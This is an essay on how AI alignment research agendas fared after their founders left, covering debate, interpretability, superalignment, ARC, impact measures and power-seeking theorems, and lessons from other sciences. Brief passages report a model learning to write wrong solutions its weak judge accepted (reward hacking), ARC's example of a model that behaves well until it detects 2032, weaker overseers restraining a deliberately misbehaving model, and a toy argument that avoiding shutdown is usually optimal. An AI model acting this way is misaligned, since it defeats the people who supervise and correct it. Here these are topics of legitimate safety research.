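The simplest explanation for MIRI ending its support is that the problems were too hard. Yudkowsky had worked on them longer than almost anyone, and he and Soares gave up on them while they still had money to spend. Researchers are still working on versions of the obstacle from 2013, and Demski calls even the simplest case, an agent trusting itself, "already difficult". AFFINE's organisers, who are committed to the subject, write that nobody has yet satisfactorily stated the core problems of alignment. They thought the proposed fellowship would very likely end without a clearly promising research result.

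The leaders' loss of hope is weaker evidence against agent foundations than it looks, because they had become pessimistic about the whole alignment field. They were judging whether work could succeed within perhaps a decade, and an agenda that needed thirty years would fail that test even if it were sound. The employee's reply suggests that the leaders rated agent foundations below some other alignment work. MIRI did not publish an assessment explaining why, although one reader of its announcement asked for one.

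The agenda arguably never had a proper trial. Four researchers over ten years put in forty researcher-years, less than the 600 or so people now in technical AI safety put in every month. Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus only from 2013 until 2017, and MIRI did not try to recruit for it in its last years there. People at MIRI worried that publication might speed up dangerous AI, and Demski found that secret research there was significantly slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets.

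This case has weaknesses too. Eleven years is a long time for any organisation to fund research with so little outside demand, and a small team can still make a breakthrough if the problem is ready for one. Demski has worked more publicly since he left, and his account of 2025 describes steady progress but no breakthrough, although he had to spend some of his time raising money. The evidence best fits a problem that needs much more time than MIRI thought was left. That would explain why MIRI's leaders ended their support while the researchers kept working. It leaves open whether anyone can solve the problem.

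AI systems may soon make it easier to tell whether slow progress in agent foundations is due to the loss of MIRI. The retrospective quotes Demski as saying that Claude 4.8, an Anthropic model, had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, after which he could simply keep making progress. It predicts that such models will improve fastest on well-specified problems, which would help more with proving a tiling theorem than with deciding what it should state. If that is right, a very small group could soon get through the mathematics that once needed a funded team. Slow progress after that would be much harder to blame on the loss of MIRI.

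## Other alignment agendas that lost or moved their founders

MIRI's agent foundations team kept working after its sponsors had given up on the subject. Founders of other alignment agendas have left or moved in various ways. Geoffrey Irving took debate with him through three changes of employer, and Chris Olah did much the same with mechanistic interpretability. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. Paul Christiano joined the US government and later came back. Peter Eckersley died, and Alex Turner changed topic and criticised some of his own papers.

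### Debate

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would let judges supervise systems that know much more than they do. Irving proposed the idea at OpenAI in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check.

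Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, where he was chief scientist. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced a new non-profit in *Sequent* on 10 June 2026 and renamed it Resolution two weeks later. Irving told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he had left AISI because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, so that move, at least, is not evidence about whether debate works.

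The agenda's main problem appeared soon after the agenda began. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people over physics problems. She fixed a series of flaws in the rules until she found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and tangled that neither side knew where the error was, and the honest debater could say only that there must be one. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Irving says there is still no good solution.

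Some of Irving's colleagues continued the work at places he had left. Jonah Brown-Cohen is still at Google DeepMind, and he and Irving published a partial answer to Barnes's problem in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their answer works for claims that break into smaller claims without depending too heavily on any one of them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on it. Brown-Cohen co-authored that paper, but Irving did not.

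Suppose a debater, Alice, has to show that most of the 99 papers on a subject support an assumption, and she says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Her opponent, Bob, can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching her. But if she says that 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn her case, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

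Bob's advantage grows when each paper's claims rest on further claims. With three levels of 99 claims each, checking everything would take almost a million human judgements. If Bob has a one in four chance at each level, he catches a lie on average once in 64 attempts, so about 300 attempts would give him a 99% chance of exposing it. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgements only as answers to look up and assumes nothing about how people reach them. Successors will therefore have to change that treatment to handle more kinds of question.

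Google DeepMind has also tested debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model deciding the rewards. With only this judge, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept its accuracy up for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Before the researchers imposed a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more.

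Other groups studying debate have no obvious connection to Irving. Carro, Mester and colleagues, who work mainly in Argentina, collected 507 decisions from human judges for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, whereas hearing from a single advocate did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it.

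Irving has complained that most later experiments on scalable oversight were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so the number of papers may exaggerate progress on the problem that stopped Barnes. Still, debate has a theoretical literature, several experimental groups and more than one institutional base. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at the AI company Anthropic, describes its debate project as a fork of the 2018 paper and related ideas. In its *Debate Sequence*, UK AISI's alignment team made scalable oversight its initial focus, and the institute later listed improvements to debate among the problems it wanted outside researchers to solve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) argues that the theory has paid too little attention to how the debaters learn.

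Irving's latest move also brought a large grant, of which $108 million is certain and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The certain part is about 65 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's panel recommended for agent foundations and related theory in 2025. It has to cover much more than debate, however, because Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and treats scalable oversight as one bet among several. If debate stalls, Resolution can stay open by moving the money to learning theory, so the grant doesn't guarantee that work on debate will continue.

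### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the reverse engineering of trained neural networks. Olah developed the approach at Google and then at OpenAI. In 2020 he and his OpenAI colleagues argued that networks contain features, which respond to recognisable things such as curves, and circuits, which combine simple features into complex ones. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and has led its interpretability research.

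OpenAI continued its interpretability research after Chris Olah left. In 2023 its researchers used GPT-4 to explain what each artificial neuron in the older GPT-2 responded to, and tested how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activity. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind, and several universities started interpretability groups.

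The history of the sparse autoencoder shows how independent these groups have become. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder redescribes the network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, and most of these features are easier to understand. In autumn 2023 Anthropic and a group of outside researchers each published a version within weeks of each other, and OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 the next year. In March 2025 Nanda's team reported that the autoencoders were worse than a much simpler classifier at spotting harmful requests, and cut back its work on them. That month Anthropic used a related method to show that one of its models chose rhyming words before writing the lines that led up to them.

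One group could lose confidence in a favourite tool while another extended it, and interpretability research did not depend on either decision. The field may no longer be growing as fast as other areas, since the MATS training programme now devotes a smaller share of its research to interpretability and more to evaluations and oversight. Olah never stopped leading his own group, so the case is good evidence that an agenda can spread beyond its founder but weaker evidence that it would survive losing him.

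### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to do this within four years, partly by building an AI system that could do alignment research itself, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

The team's best-known experiment was about weak-to-strong generalisation. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The small model stood in for people, and the larger one for a future system that knows more than its supervisors. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, the stronger models "consistently surpass" their weak supervisors. The team measured the gain as a fraction of the gap between the small model's score and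 the score the larger model would reach if trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 80%, a larger model that scores 70% after training on the small model's labels recovers half the gap. Kenton and colleagues' figure of 45% uses the same measure.

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that OpenAI had been putting products ahead of safety. The company dissolved the team and spread its members among other groups. *OpenAI Promised 20% of Its Computing Power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said the team never received that computing power. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, and Sutskever soon founded Safe Superintelligence.

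Research on weak-to-strong generalisation nevertheless continued, much of it by people who had never belonged to the team. Theorists studied when a strong student outperforms its weak teacher, and related the size of the gain to how much the student's answers differ from the teacher's. Two papers from summer 2026, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, developed new training methods. The second uses weaker models as critics of stronger ones. These newcomers needed little from the founders because anyone with a small model and a larger one can repeat the basic experiment, and in December 2023 OpenAI had released code for it and offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

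Other organizations are also pursuing the plan for an automated researcher. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a post about using language models to speed up research on scalable oversight (reprinted in the newsletter Fred Talks, 2026). Resolution is also counting heavily on automation. It is hard to say how much of this descends from OpenAI's team, since many people would have had the idea once AI systems could write code and proofs. Later work descends more clearly from the weak-to-strong experiment, but that was only one part of what the team had set out to do.

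### The Alignment Research Center

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, notes its reputation for unusually abstract work. ARC's researchers want to explain a neural network's behaviour so precisely that an algorithm could use the explanation to predict what the network will do in unfamiliar situations. Developers could then train the network to avoid the failures the algorithm predicts. Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, so long as the algorithm can use it.

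In April 2024 Christiano left the Alignment Research Center, a small group that had paused hiring in January, to become head of AI safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. Jacob Hilton and a few others carried on in Christiano's absence and turned a rather philosophical programme into a list of mathematical problems.

The central idea concerns sampling, the usual way to estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. Sampling is poor at finding rare failures: if a network fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing the failure. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Under the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) matching sampling principle, roughly, an algorithm with a good explanation of a network should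 estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that this and similar ideas produced many concrete problems over about 15 months, and that the earlier public accounts of the agenda are now out of date. ARC also opened a contest for outsiders to improve its estimates for simple random networks.

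Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the second half of 2026, while Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano puts the chance of ARC reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He gives less than even odds to the crucial assumption that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. He still spends a day a week at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

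The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) questions therefore survived more than two years without their founder, Christiano, in charge, and its researchers stated them more precisely at the end of that period than at the start. But Christiano may never have fully stopped contributing, since ARC credits joint work to him and four others in one of its research posts. He also left for another AI safety job without rejecting the agenda, so staff and funders had no reason to think he had lost faith in it. Few people outside ARC use the results yet.

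### Impact measures and the power-seeking theorems

Turner began his doctoral research in 2018 with the problem of side effects. A robot told to cross a room quickly might smash a vase because nobody said to avoid it. Listing everything the robot should leave alone would be impractical, but it might be easier to recognise and penalise actions with large effects.

His measure, attainable utility preservation, judges an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total score the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for a is

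|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, a₀)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, a₀)|.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of its ordinary reward minus λ times the penalty, after dividing the penalty by a scaling factor. A larger λ makes it more cautious. Suppose there are two other goals, the agent could score 10 on each after doing nothing, and the scaling factor is the sum of those scores, 20. The fast route smashes the vase and cuts the second score to 4, a penalty of 6. The careful route goes round the vase and cuts the second score to 9, a penalty of 1. If the fast route earns a reward of 1.0, the careful route earns 0.9, and λ is 2, then the fast route has a value of 1.0 − 2 × 6/20 = 0.4 and the careful route has a value of 0.9 − 2 × 1/20 = 0.8. The agent therefore goes round the vase, although nobody told it what a vase is worth.

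From 2019 Turner also tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. For example, an agent might be able to allow someone to shut it down, which leads to one final state, or avoid this and choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four states, avoiding shutdown is best in three cases out of four. In 2021 Turner and his colleagues proved a much more general version, that in decision problems with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

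Turner already had doubts in 2021, when he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective was an "unnatural or improper frame" for the kind of alignment people want. By the end of 2022 he had turned from theory to experiments on neural networks, and he later joined Google DeepMind. He went on to criticise the power-seeking papers for treating reward as what an agent wants, when reward is a signal that shapes the agent during training and the trained agent may want something else. He admitted that he had sometimes imagined retracting the best-known of them. Another leading researcher on impact measures had also left the topic but still valued the power-seeking paper for persuading sceptical colleagues that the danger was real.

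Overman and Bayati (2026) have since adapted the impact measure to a different setting in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They kept the form of Turner's penalty but replaced the scores on other goals with ratings from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. Their method also adjusts λ automatically. After each action, it subtracts the tolerated harm from the harm done, multiplies the result by a fixed step, and adds it to λ. With a tolerance of 5% and a step of 0.1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so λ has no net change when one action in twenty is harmful. In tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger model that the researchers had set up to misbehave.

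Proofs about power-seeking seem to have nearly stopped, and the latest follow-up theorem cited in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) dates from 2023. Thorstad, a philosopher, takes Turner's model as the leading example of its kind and argues that it proves too little. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, since he cares about other things too. Similarly, AI systems might find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity for it. Thorstad doubts that even goal-directed agents would seek power at any price, whereas Turner doubts that training produces agents that maximise their reward. Irving, however, told 80,000 Hours that the basic story of power as a useful step towards most goals seems right to him. The question is still in dispute, although Turner, its most prominent theorist, no longer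 works on it.

### The AI Objectives Institute

Eckersley, a computer scientist known for his work on internet privacy and encryption, helped found the AI Objectives Institute in 2021. He was interested in what AI systems and economic institutions actually optimise. Companies and markets, like badly designed AI systems, can pursue narrow targets at the expense of what people value, and he hoped that work on one problem would help with the other.

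Peter Eckersley died in September 2022, aged 43, when the AI Objectives Institute, which he co-founded, was about a year old. His colleagues kept it open. Its best-known project since then is Talk to the City, a program that uses language models to sort large numbers of people's comments on an issue into themes, with links to the original comments. Deger Turan led the institute for a time and left in 2024 to run Metaculus, a forecasting website. The institute was still developing the program in 2025, after at least two changes of leader.

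It is much less clear that Eckersley's agenda has survived. A tool that helps governments hear what people want fits his concern with better objectives, but it doesn't require anyone to study markets as optimisers. He had so little time that he left little method to inherit or literature to cite. Studies of star scientists' deaths give hardly any guidance here, because those scientists left dozens or hundreds of papers on established problems.

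### How the agendas fared

The table applies the four measures of survival to each agenda, with Turner's two lines of work in separate rows.

| Agenda | Founder's exit | People | Questions | Methods | Use by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Moved employer three times and still contributes | Several groups, some with no tie to Irving | Alive, with the main obstacle unsolved | In use, with new protocols | Growing, mainly in experiments on training |
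| Mechanistic interpretability | Moved employer and still leads a group | 100 to 200 in 2025, by Arb Research's estimate | Alive | In use, though groups disagree about which work | Wide |
| Superalignment | Both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team | Team dispersed, but newcomers took up one experiment | Alive elsewhere | Weak-to-strong experiment in use | Wide for that experiment |
| ARC's theory | Left for government and returned | A small group | Alive and more precise | Much changed | Little |
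| Impact measures | Changed topic | Very few | Mostly dormant | Adapted for language models | Occasional |
| Power-seeking theorems | Changed topic and criticised the framing | Very few | Alive, partly among philosophers | Little used | Mostly citation and criticism |
| AI Objectives Institute | Died | Institute still open under new leaders | Partly alive | Mostly new | Some use of its software |

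None of the agendas has vanished, but few have survived by every measure. Superalignment's team fared worst, yet one of its experiments has led to more follow-up work than anything from ARC, whose team stayed together. Judging the two only by whether the host organisation kept its commitment would rank them in the wrong order.

### What the survivors had in common

The agendas that spread most widely gave strangers something to do without the founder's help. A graduate student can train a sparse autoencoder on a small public model or repeat the weak-to-strong experiment in a few weeks, much as a newcomer to the phage group could learn to count clear spots in a dish. But a repeatable method was not enough for impact measures. Turner published a formula and code that others could run in small simulated worlds, but most of the field soon turned to language models, for which nobody could compute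 the scores the formula needs. The idea became useful again once Overman and Bayati replaced those scores with something a language model can supply.

ARC's agenda does not fit this pattern, because its mathematics is hard to learn and AI companies have shown little interest in it. It lasted because it had its own organisation, a successor who already worked there, and a founder who still believed in it. Agent foundations at MIRI was similar work by a similar number of people, but its researchers lost their salaries when MIRI's leaders stopped expecting it to succeed. The comparison suggests that a small theoretical agenda depends less on its founder's presence than on whether the people who control its budget still expect it to succeed. These are only two cases, though, and Christiano may have had the better idea.

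Merit is hard to separate from the other explanations, though it is the one most researchers would like to believe. A good agenda should attract money, companies and students, and mechanistic interpretability has attracted all three. Turner's topics may have shrunk because his doubts about them were correct, or because he was the person best able to recruit for them and was telling people about their faults. Debate has attracted plenty of researchers although its central problem remains unsolved, perhaps because they think the problem is worth solving, or perhaps only because the experiments are easy to publish.

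Funders backed people as well as ideas. Resolution's founders cited their senior leaders' scientific reputations to explain why a new organisation could attract good theorists, and its first funder confirmed a grant of up to $160 million six weeks after the initial conversation. Nobody knows whether Coefficient Giving would have given as much for the same research areas without Irving. By contrast, researchers outside OpenAI kept working on weak-to-strong generalisation after the company broke up its team. But OpenAI had already helped to fund the outside work, so this does not show that the subject could have spread without money.

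Demand from companies matters most when an agenda solves a problem they already have. Developers need a way to reward models for tasks whose answers nobody can check automatically, and both debate and weak-to-strong training address this directly. Impact measures were meant for agents that would misread a simple instruction, but modern language models usually understand that a request to clean a room does not include breaking things. Demand also partly determines how many people are trained, because students choose subjects that lead to jobs. With half a dozen cases, it isn't possible to hold one of these factors fixed while the others vary.

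The cases also overlap. Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote the debate paper together, and Amodei now runs Anthropic, which employs both Olah and Leike. Barnes ran her debates for Irving at OpenAI and later worked with Christiano at ARC. An ARC research post thanks Irving for his comments, and Resolution lists ARC's kind of work among the areas it would like to support. These people knew and hired one another and had access to many of the same funders, so their agendas had a better chance of continuing elsewhere than an outsider's. As with the older research schools, the list leaves out agendas that disappeared unnoticed.

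Two developments could soon help distinguish between some of the explanations. Resolution has named agent foundations among its first research areas, so the field may get far more money without becoming more appealing to AI companies. If its output and number of researchers then rise sharply, lack of money will look like the better explanation for its recent difficulties. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance that its researchers will find out within six to twelve months. A clear failure would show that a well-run small group can keep an agenda alive for years even if the agenda is wrong.

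## Practices that keep a research direction alive

The alignment agendas differ in too many ways to show which practice kept any of them going. Other sciences offer better evidence on some practices, because researchers could compare many similar cases, but for other practices the evidence is one famous example. This work mostly counted citations, papers or recruits, and hardly any of it measured whether an agenda outlived its founder, so each result bears on only part of the question.

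### Shared materials and tools

Successors can continue a founder's work more easily if they can get the founder's materials, such as cells, programs or data. Biologists used to get materials mainly by writing to the laboratory that made them. Somebody there had to reply, find the right tube and agree to help a possible rival. In 2004 Melina Fan, who was finishing a doctorate in Boston, asked 20 laboratories for plasmids, which are pieces of DNA that carry particular genes. Perhaps half answered, according to Scudellari's *Sharing Made Easy*.

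Materials shared between researchers also get mixed up. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that dozens of widely used cell lines were contaminated with HeLa, a vigorous line grown from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer, which meant that some scientists had spent years studying the wrong cells.

A biological resource centre stores materials, checks their identity and sends them to any scientist who pays the fee. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia. In the late 1960s Thomas Brock found a bacterium in Yellowstone's hot springs that could survive rapid heating and cooling. Nobody had a practical use for it, but ATCC kept it. More than 15 years later Kary Mullis needed a material with that property for the polymerase chain reaction, now the standard way to copy DNA.

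To find out how much difference such a centre makes, Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, identified three collections that had moved into ATCC for reasons unrelated to their popularity. Two came from the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering in the early 1980s, when those institutions were short of money. The third belonged to Adi Gazdar, who left the National Cancer Institute for a post in Texas, and ATCC began adding his cells in 1994. His case resembles a founder's exit because he left and an institution took over his collection.

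The two economists linked the materials to the 108 articles that had first described them, and matched each with a similar article, usually from the same journal and year. In a difference-in-differences comparison, citations to the 108 articles rose by between 57% and 135% after the move, depending on the method. In an earlier version of the paper, Furman and Stern (2006), which used a slightly different sample, the gain grew from about 20% just after the move to more than 100% ten years later. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, which summarises the published paper, the gain was 116% for articles in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading journals.

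All three collections were open to other scientists before they moved, and their keepers exchanged materials with colleagues. After the move, an institution guaranteed the quality and supply. A founder who promises to share materials on request therefore does much less for successors than one who deposits them with an institution.

This is some of the best evidence for any of the practices, because the timing of the transfers depended on budgets and a job move. But there were only three transfers, and only six of the articles came from Gazdar's collection. In the 2006 version, those six had the smallest gain, 55%, perhaps because there were fewer years to observe it. Furman and Stern also saw a slight rise in citations two or three years before the moves. It appeared with some statistical methods and not others, but they thought it called for some caution. The practice protects methods and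 results better than questions. A citation shows only that somebody used the cells or the findings, as the crop scientists used the botanist's drying chamber.

In 2022, Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a free program for inspecting what happens inside a language model. He later handed its maintenance to others, so mechanistic interpretability students can use his methods without his help.

Collections of research material also need looking after. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* describes long-term sustainability as a particular difficulty for such collections, most of which depend on a university or other research institution. Furman and Stern mention three university collections that needed a new home in January 2002, two of which were defunct by July.

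### Prizes and dedicated funding

A prize shows people outside a subject that somebody respected thinks it matters, but it could also suggest to them that the best work is over. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) ran the largest test of which effect is stronger, in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*. They collected 405 prizes, awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked each winner to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gave 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had no prize but had grown at the same rate in each of the previous ten years, in papers, citations, newcomers and three other measures.

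The prizewinning topics began to pull ahead of the topics they were matched with the year after the award. Ten years later, they were producing 40% more papers and attracting 37% more newcomers, about half of whom were publishing for the first time. They also had 55% more established researchers still publishing on them. The gains were greatest when the prize rewarded recent work, was specific to one discipline and came with money.

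Individual topics vary widely around these averages. Only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their five matches, when chance alone would give about half. Jin and colleagues state that their comparison does not establish cause. Prize committees consist of experts, who may notice that a topic is about to grow before its paper counts show it, and matching topics on past growth cannot correct for that.

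The result is compatible with the study of Fields medallists, who published less after the medal and often moved to unfamiliar topics. A prize may draw new researchers to a topic while its winner moves on, in which case the topic outlasts its founder's interest.

Funding did not explain the growth. Jin and colleagues examined 2,853 of the topics that had received grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that the number of grants stayed roughly level before and after the prize. They also cite earlier work showing that funding only weakly influences scientists' choice of direction. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to attract people to an unpopular subfield with grants. It is much weaker evidence about keeping people who are already there, since scientists on NIH-funded topics had laboratories and salaries, while the agent foundations team had lost theirs. The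 data also leave out the smallest agendas, because the database only included topics that had a Wikipedia article.

The main example of dedicated government funding in alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million from several partners and grants of up to £1 million. It publishes a list of problems it wants solved, including improvements to debate, and invites people from neighbouring fields to apply. A fund like this can keep a question alive by paying researchers to work on it even if they have never met its founder. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate, was the institute's chief scientist when the fund began and has since left. Whether later rounds still fund debate will show how much the choice of problems depended on him.

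### Training and mentoring programmes

Training raises the average number of successors per researcher, which determines whether an agenda dies out in the branching model. It also matters because students suffer most when researchers leave suddenly, as they did in German mathematics departments after 1933.

MATS, the largest programme of this kind in alignment, pairs each participant with an established researcher for about ten weeks. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between 2021 and 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person was working on making AI more capable.

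The 72 respondents were 46% of participants, and people who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it. If none of the non-respondents were still working on alignment, the true share would be about 36%, rather than the 78% found among respondents. If all of them were, it would be 90%. MATS also chooses applicants who are already keen and able, and many might have entered the field without it. A comparison with people who narrowly missed a place would help separate the programme's effect from that of selection.

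The survey also doesn't measure whether agendas survive, because it counted everyone who stayed in alignment, whether or not they stayed with their mentor's approach. Some alumni have started their own lines of work, helping to found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and Timaeus, which studies how a network's structure develops during training. MATS has also moved some of its places away from interpretability, so a general programme like this seems likely to protect the field while letting individual agendas shrink.

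The phage group's summer course taught newcomers one set of techniques. AFFINE's seminar is the closest equivalent in agent foundations, but it has run only once.

### A journal of one's own

B. F. Skinner founded behaviour analysis, which explains what animals and people do by the consequences of their past behaviour. He liked to record one animal's behaviour over many hours, whereas most American experimental psychologists compared groups of animals and applied statistical tests. Skinner was famous enough to publish work like this anyway, but his followers were not.

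*A Fundação do JEAB e o Isolamento Histórico da Análise do Comportamento* (Cruz, 2016) describes how Skinner's followers started their own journal after others kept rejecting their papers. They already had a conference, begun in 1945, a university curriculum from 1946 and a textbook from 1950. But in 1951 the editor of the leading journal for their kind of work told contributors to avoid presenting data from individual subjects whenever possible. In April 1957 a group of them met in a hotel room during a psychology convention and agreed to start the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (JEAB), which published its first issue in 1958.

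The journal succeeded quickly. Subscriptions rose, research was established at leading universities, and grants came from several sources, according to an account of the journal's first 15 years reprinted in *Did ABA Just Save Basic Behavior Science?* (Association for Behavior Analysis International, 2025). In 1964 the American Psychological Association gave the group its own division, the only one devoted to a single scientist's approach.

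The rival schools of Clark Hull at Yale and Edward Tolman at Berkeley fared worse than Skinner's. Both men also built general theories from experiments on rats, and in the 1940s Hull had more influence than Skinner. Hull died in 1952 and Tolman in 1959, and by the 1970s few psychologists would have called themselves followers of either. Hull's students ran the sort of group experiments that established journals wanted, so they did not need a journal of their own and had little to keep them working as a group once their theory lost favour.

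JEAB may not explain the difference, because Skinner's school had two other advantages, either of which might have been enough to keep it going without a journal. Skinner lived until 1990, more than thirty years after the journal began. Therapists and teachers also used the school's methods, and in time acquired professional credentials and steady payment from insurers and other third parties.

Cruz shows that the journal also caused problems almost at once. The founders disagreed about whether to accept papers that used other methods. Ogden Lindsley, who favoured accepting them, recalled that Skinner, Charles Ferster and Fred Keller did too. They lost to a stricter group that included Murray Sidman. JEAB later rejected one of Lindsley's papers, on psychotic behaviour. Another journal accepted it without changes, and a reprint won a psychiatric association's annual prize in 1962. Colleagues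 founded a second journal in 1968, partly because JEAB had rejected applied research. David Krantz, a psychologist who studied the group in the early 1970s, interviewed someone who complained that JEAB was treating innovators as the old journal had treated JEAB's founders.

So the behaviour analysts who inherited the agenda guarded it more strictly than its founder wished. This is only one case, but the danger is clearer here than in the life sciences, where the collaborators of star scientists who died may have kept some newcomers out.

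The *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (JEAB) then became isolated. An analysis of citations from 1970 to 1989 found that JEAB continued to cite its own articles at a higher rate than related journals did, according to its abstract on the training site Behaviorist Book Club. Skinner acknowledged the problem in a passage reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*. He blamed early rejections for the need for a new journal, but conceded that it had "never been widely read outside the field".

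ABAI's *Modest Proposal*, a satirical post, calls for the abolition of every journal and association in behaviour analysis, so that its researchers would have to persuade sceptics again. It notes that JEAB was the 117th most cited journal in science in 1972 and the 4,101st in 2023. The comparison exaggerates the decline, as the post partly admits, because rankings now include far more journals and the average number of citations per JEAB article has hardly changed. The post also argues that established journals were printing some of the best work before JEAB was founded in 1958, so behaviour analysts were beginning to win the argument when they withdrew to their own journal. That looks optimistic given Cruz's evidence of repeated rejections, at least for less famous researchers. The history supports the view that a separate journal kept the work going and narrowed its readership.

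Alignment researchers have their own outlets too. Chris Olah's team at Anthropic publishes long articles on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and theorists post much of their work on the Alignment Forum. Interpretability researchers also run workshops at the main machine-learning conferences, where some reviewers and passers-by don't share their assumptions. Agent foundations has the Iliad conferences but much less exposure to outsiders. Since a subfield with a narrow audience is more likely to collapse, the workshops may help it survive more than another forum for members would.

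### Problem lists and textbooks

A founder's sense of which questions matter is probably the hardest thing to pass on, and a list of open problems is the most direct way to try to write it down. In the 1930s Stefan Banach and other mathematicians in Lwów, then in Poland, kept a notebook of unsolved problems at the Scottish Café. The Second World War destroyed their community, and Banach died in 1945, but the notebook survived. Stanisław Ulam, who had emigrated to the United States, translated it and sent copies to colleagues. In 1972 Per Enflo, a young Swedish mathematician, solved a problem that Stanisław Mazur had entered in 1936.

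The notebook worked because a mathematician in another country could understand each question and recognise an answer to it without the author's help. Many research agendas have no questions like that. There is no controlled study of problem lists, and the famous ones come from subjects that were flourishing anyway, so it is hard to say how many useful lists went unread.

Textbooks can train people in a research agenda but can't employ them, and their record of keeping agendas alive is mixed. Textbooks on invariant theory did not attract enough students to keep the field going, though they were still available when it revived. Keller's 1950 textbook and its accompanying curriculum gave behaviour analysis a supply of trained students, who then had trouble getting published.

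At the end of 2022, Nanda wrote a list of 200 open problems in interpretability, marked by difficulty so that beginners could choose one they had some chance of solving. The Alignment Research Center's contest on estimating the behaviour of random networks serves a similar purpose, because entrants can compare their errors without accepting the centre's larger hopes. Such a list would be harder to write for agent foundations, where stating the problem properly is often most of the work.

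### Rules of succession

Most research groups replace their leader only when they have to. The best-known exception is Nicolas Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who publish under that name and must leave by the age of 50. André Weil, Henri Cartan and a few friends started the group in France in the mid-1930s to write a modern analysis textbook, which grew into a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. To recruit younger members, the group invites candidates to its meetings as "guinea pigs" and sees how they argue. Nobody signs a chapter, and the members criticise and rewrite one another's drafts until they all accept the result.

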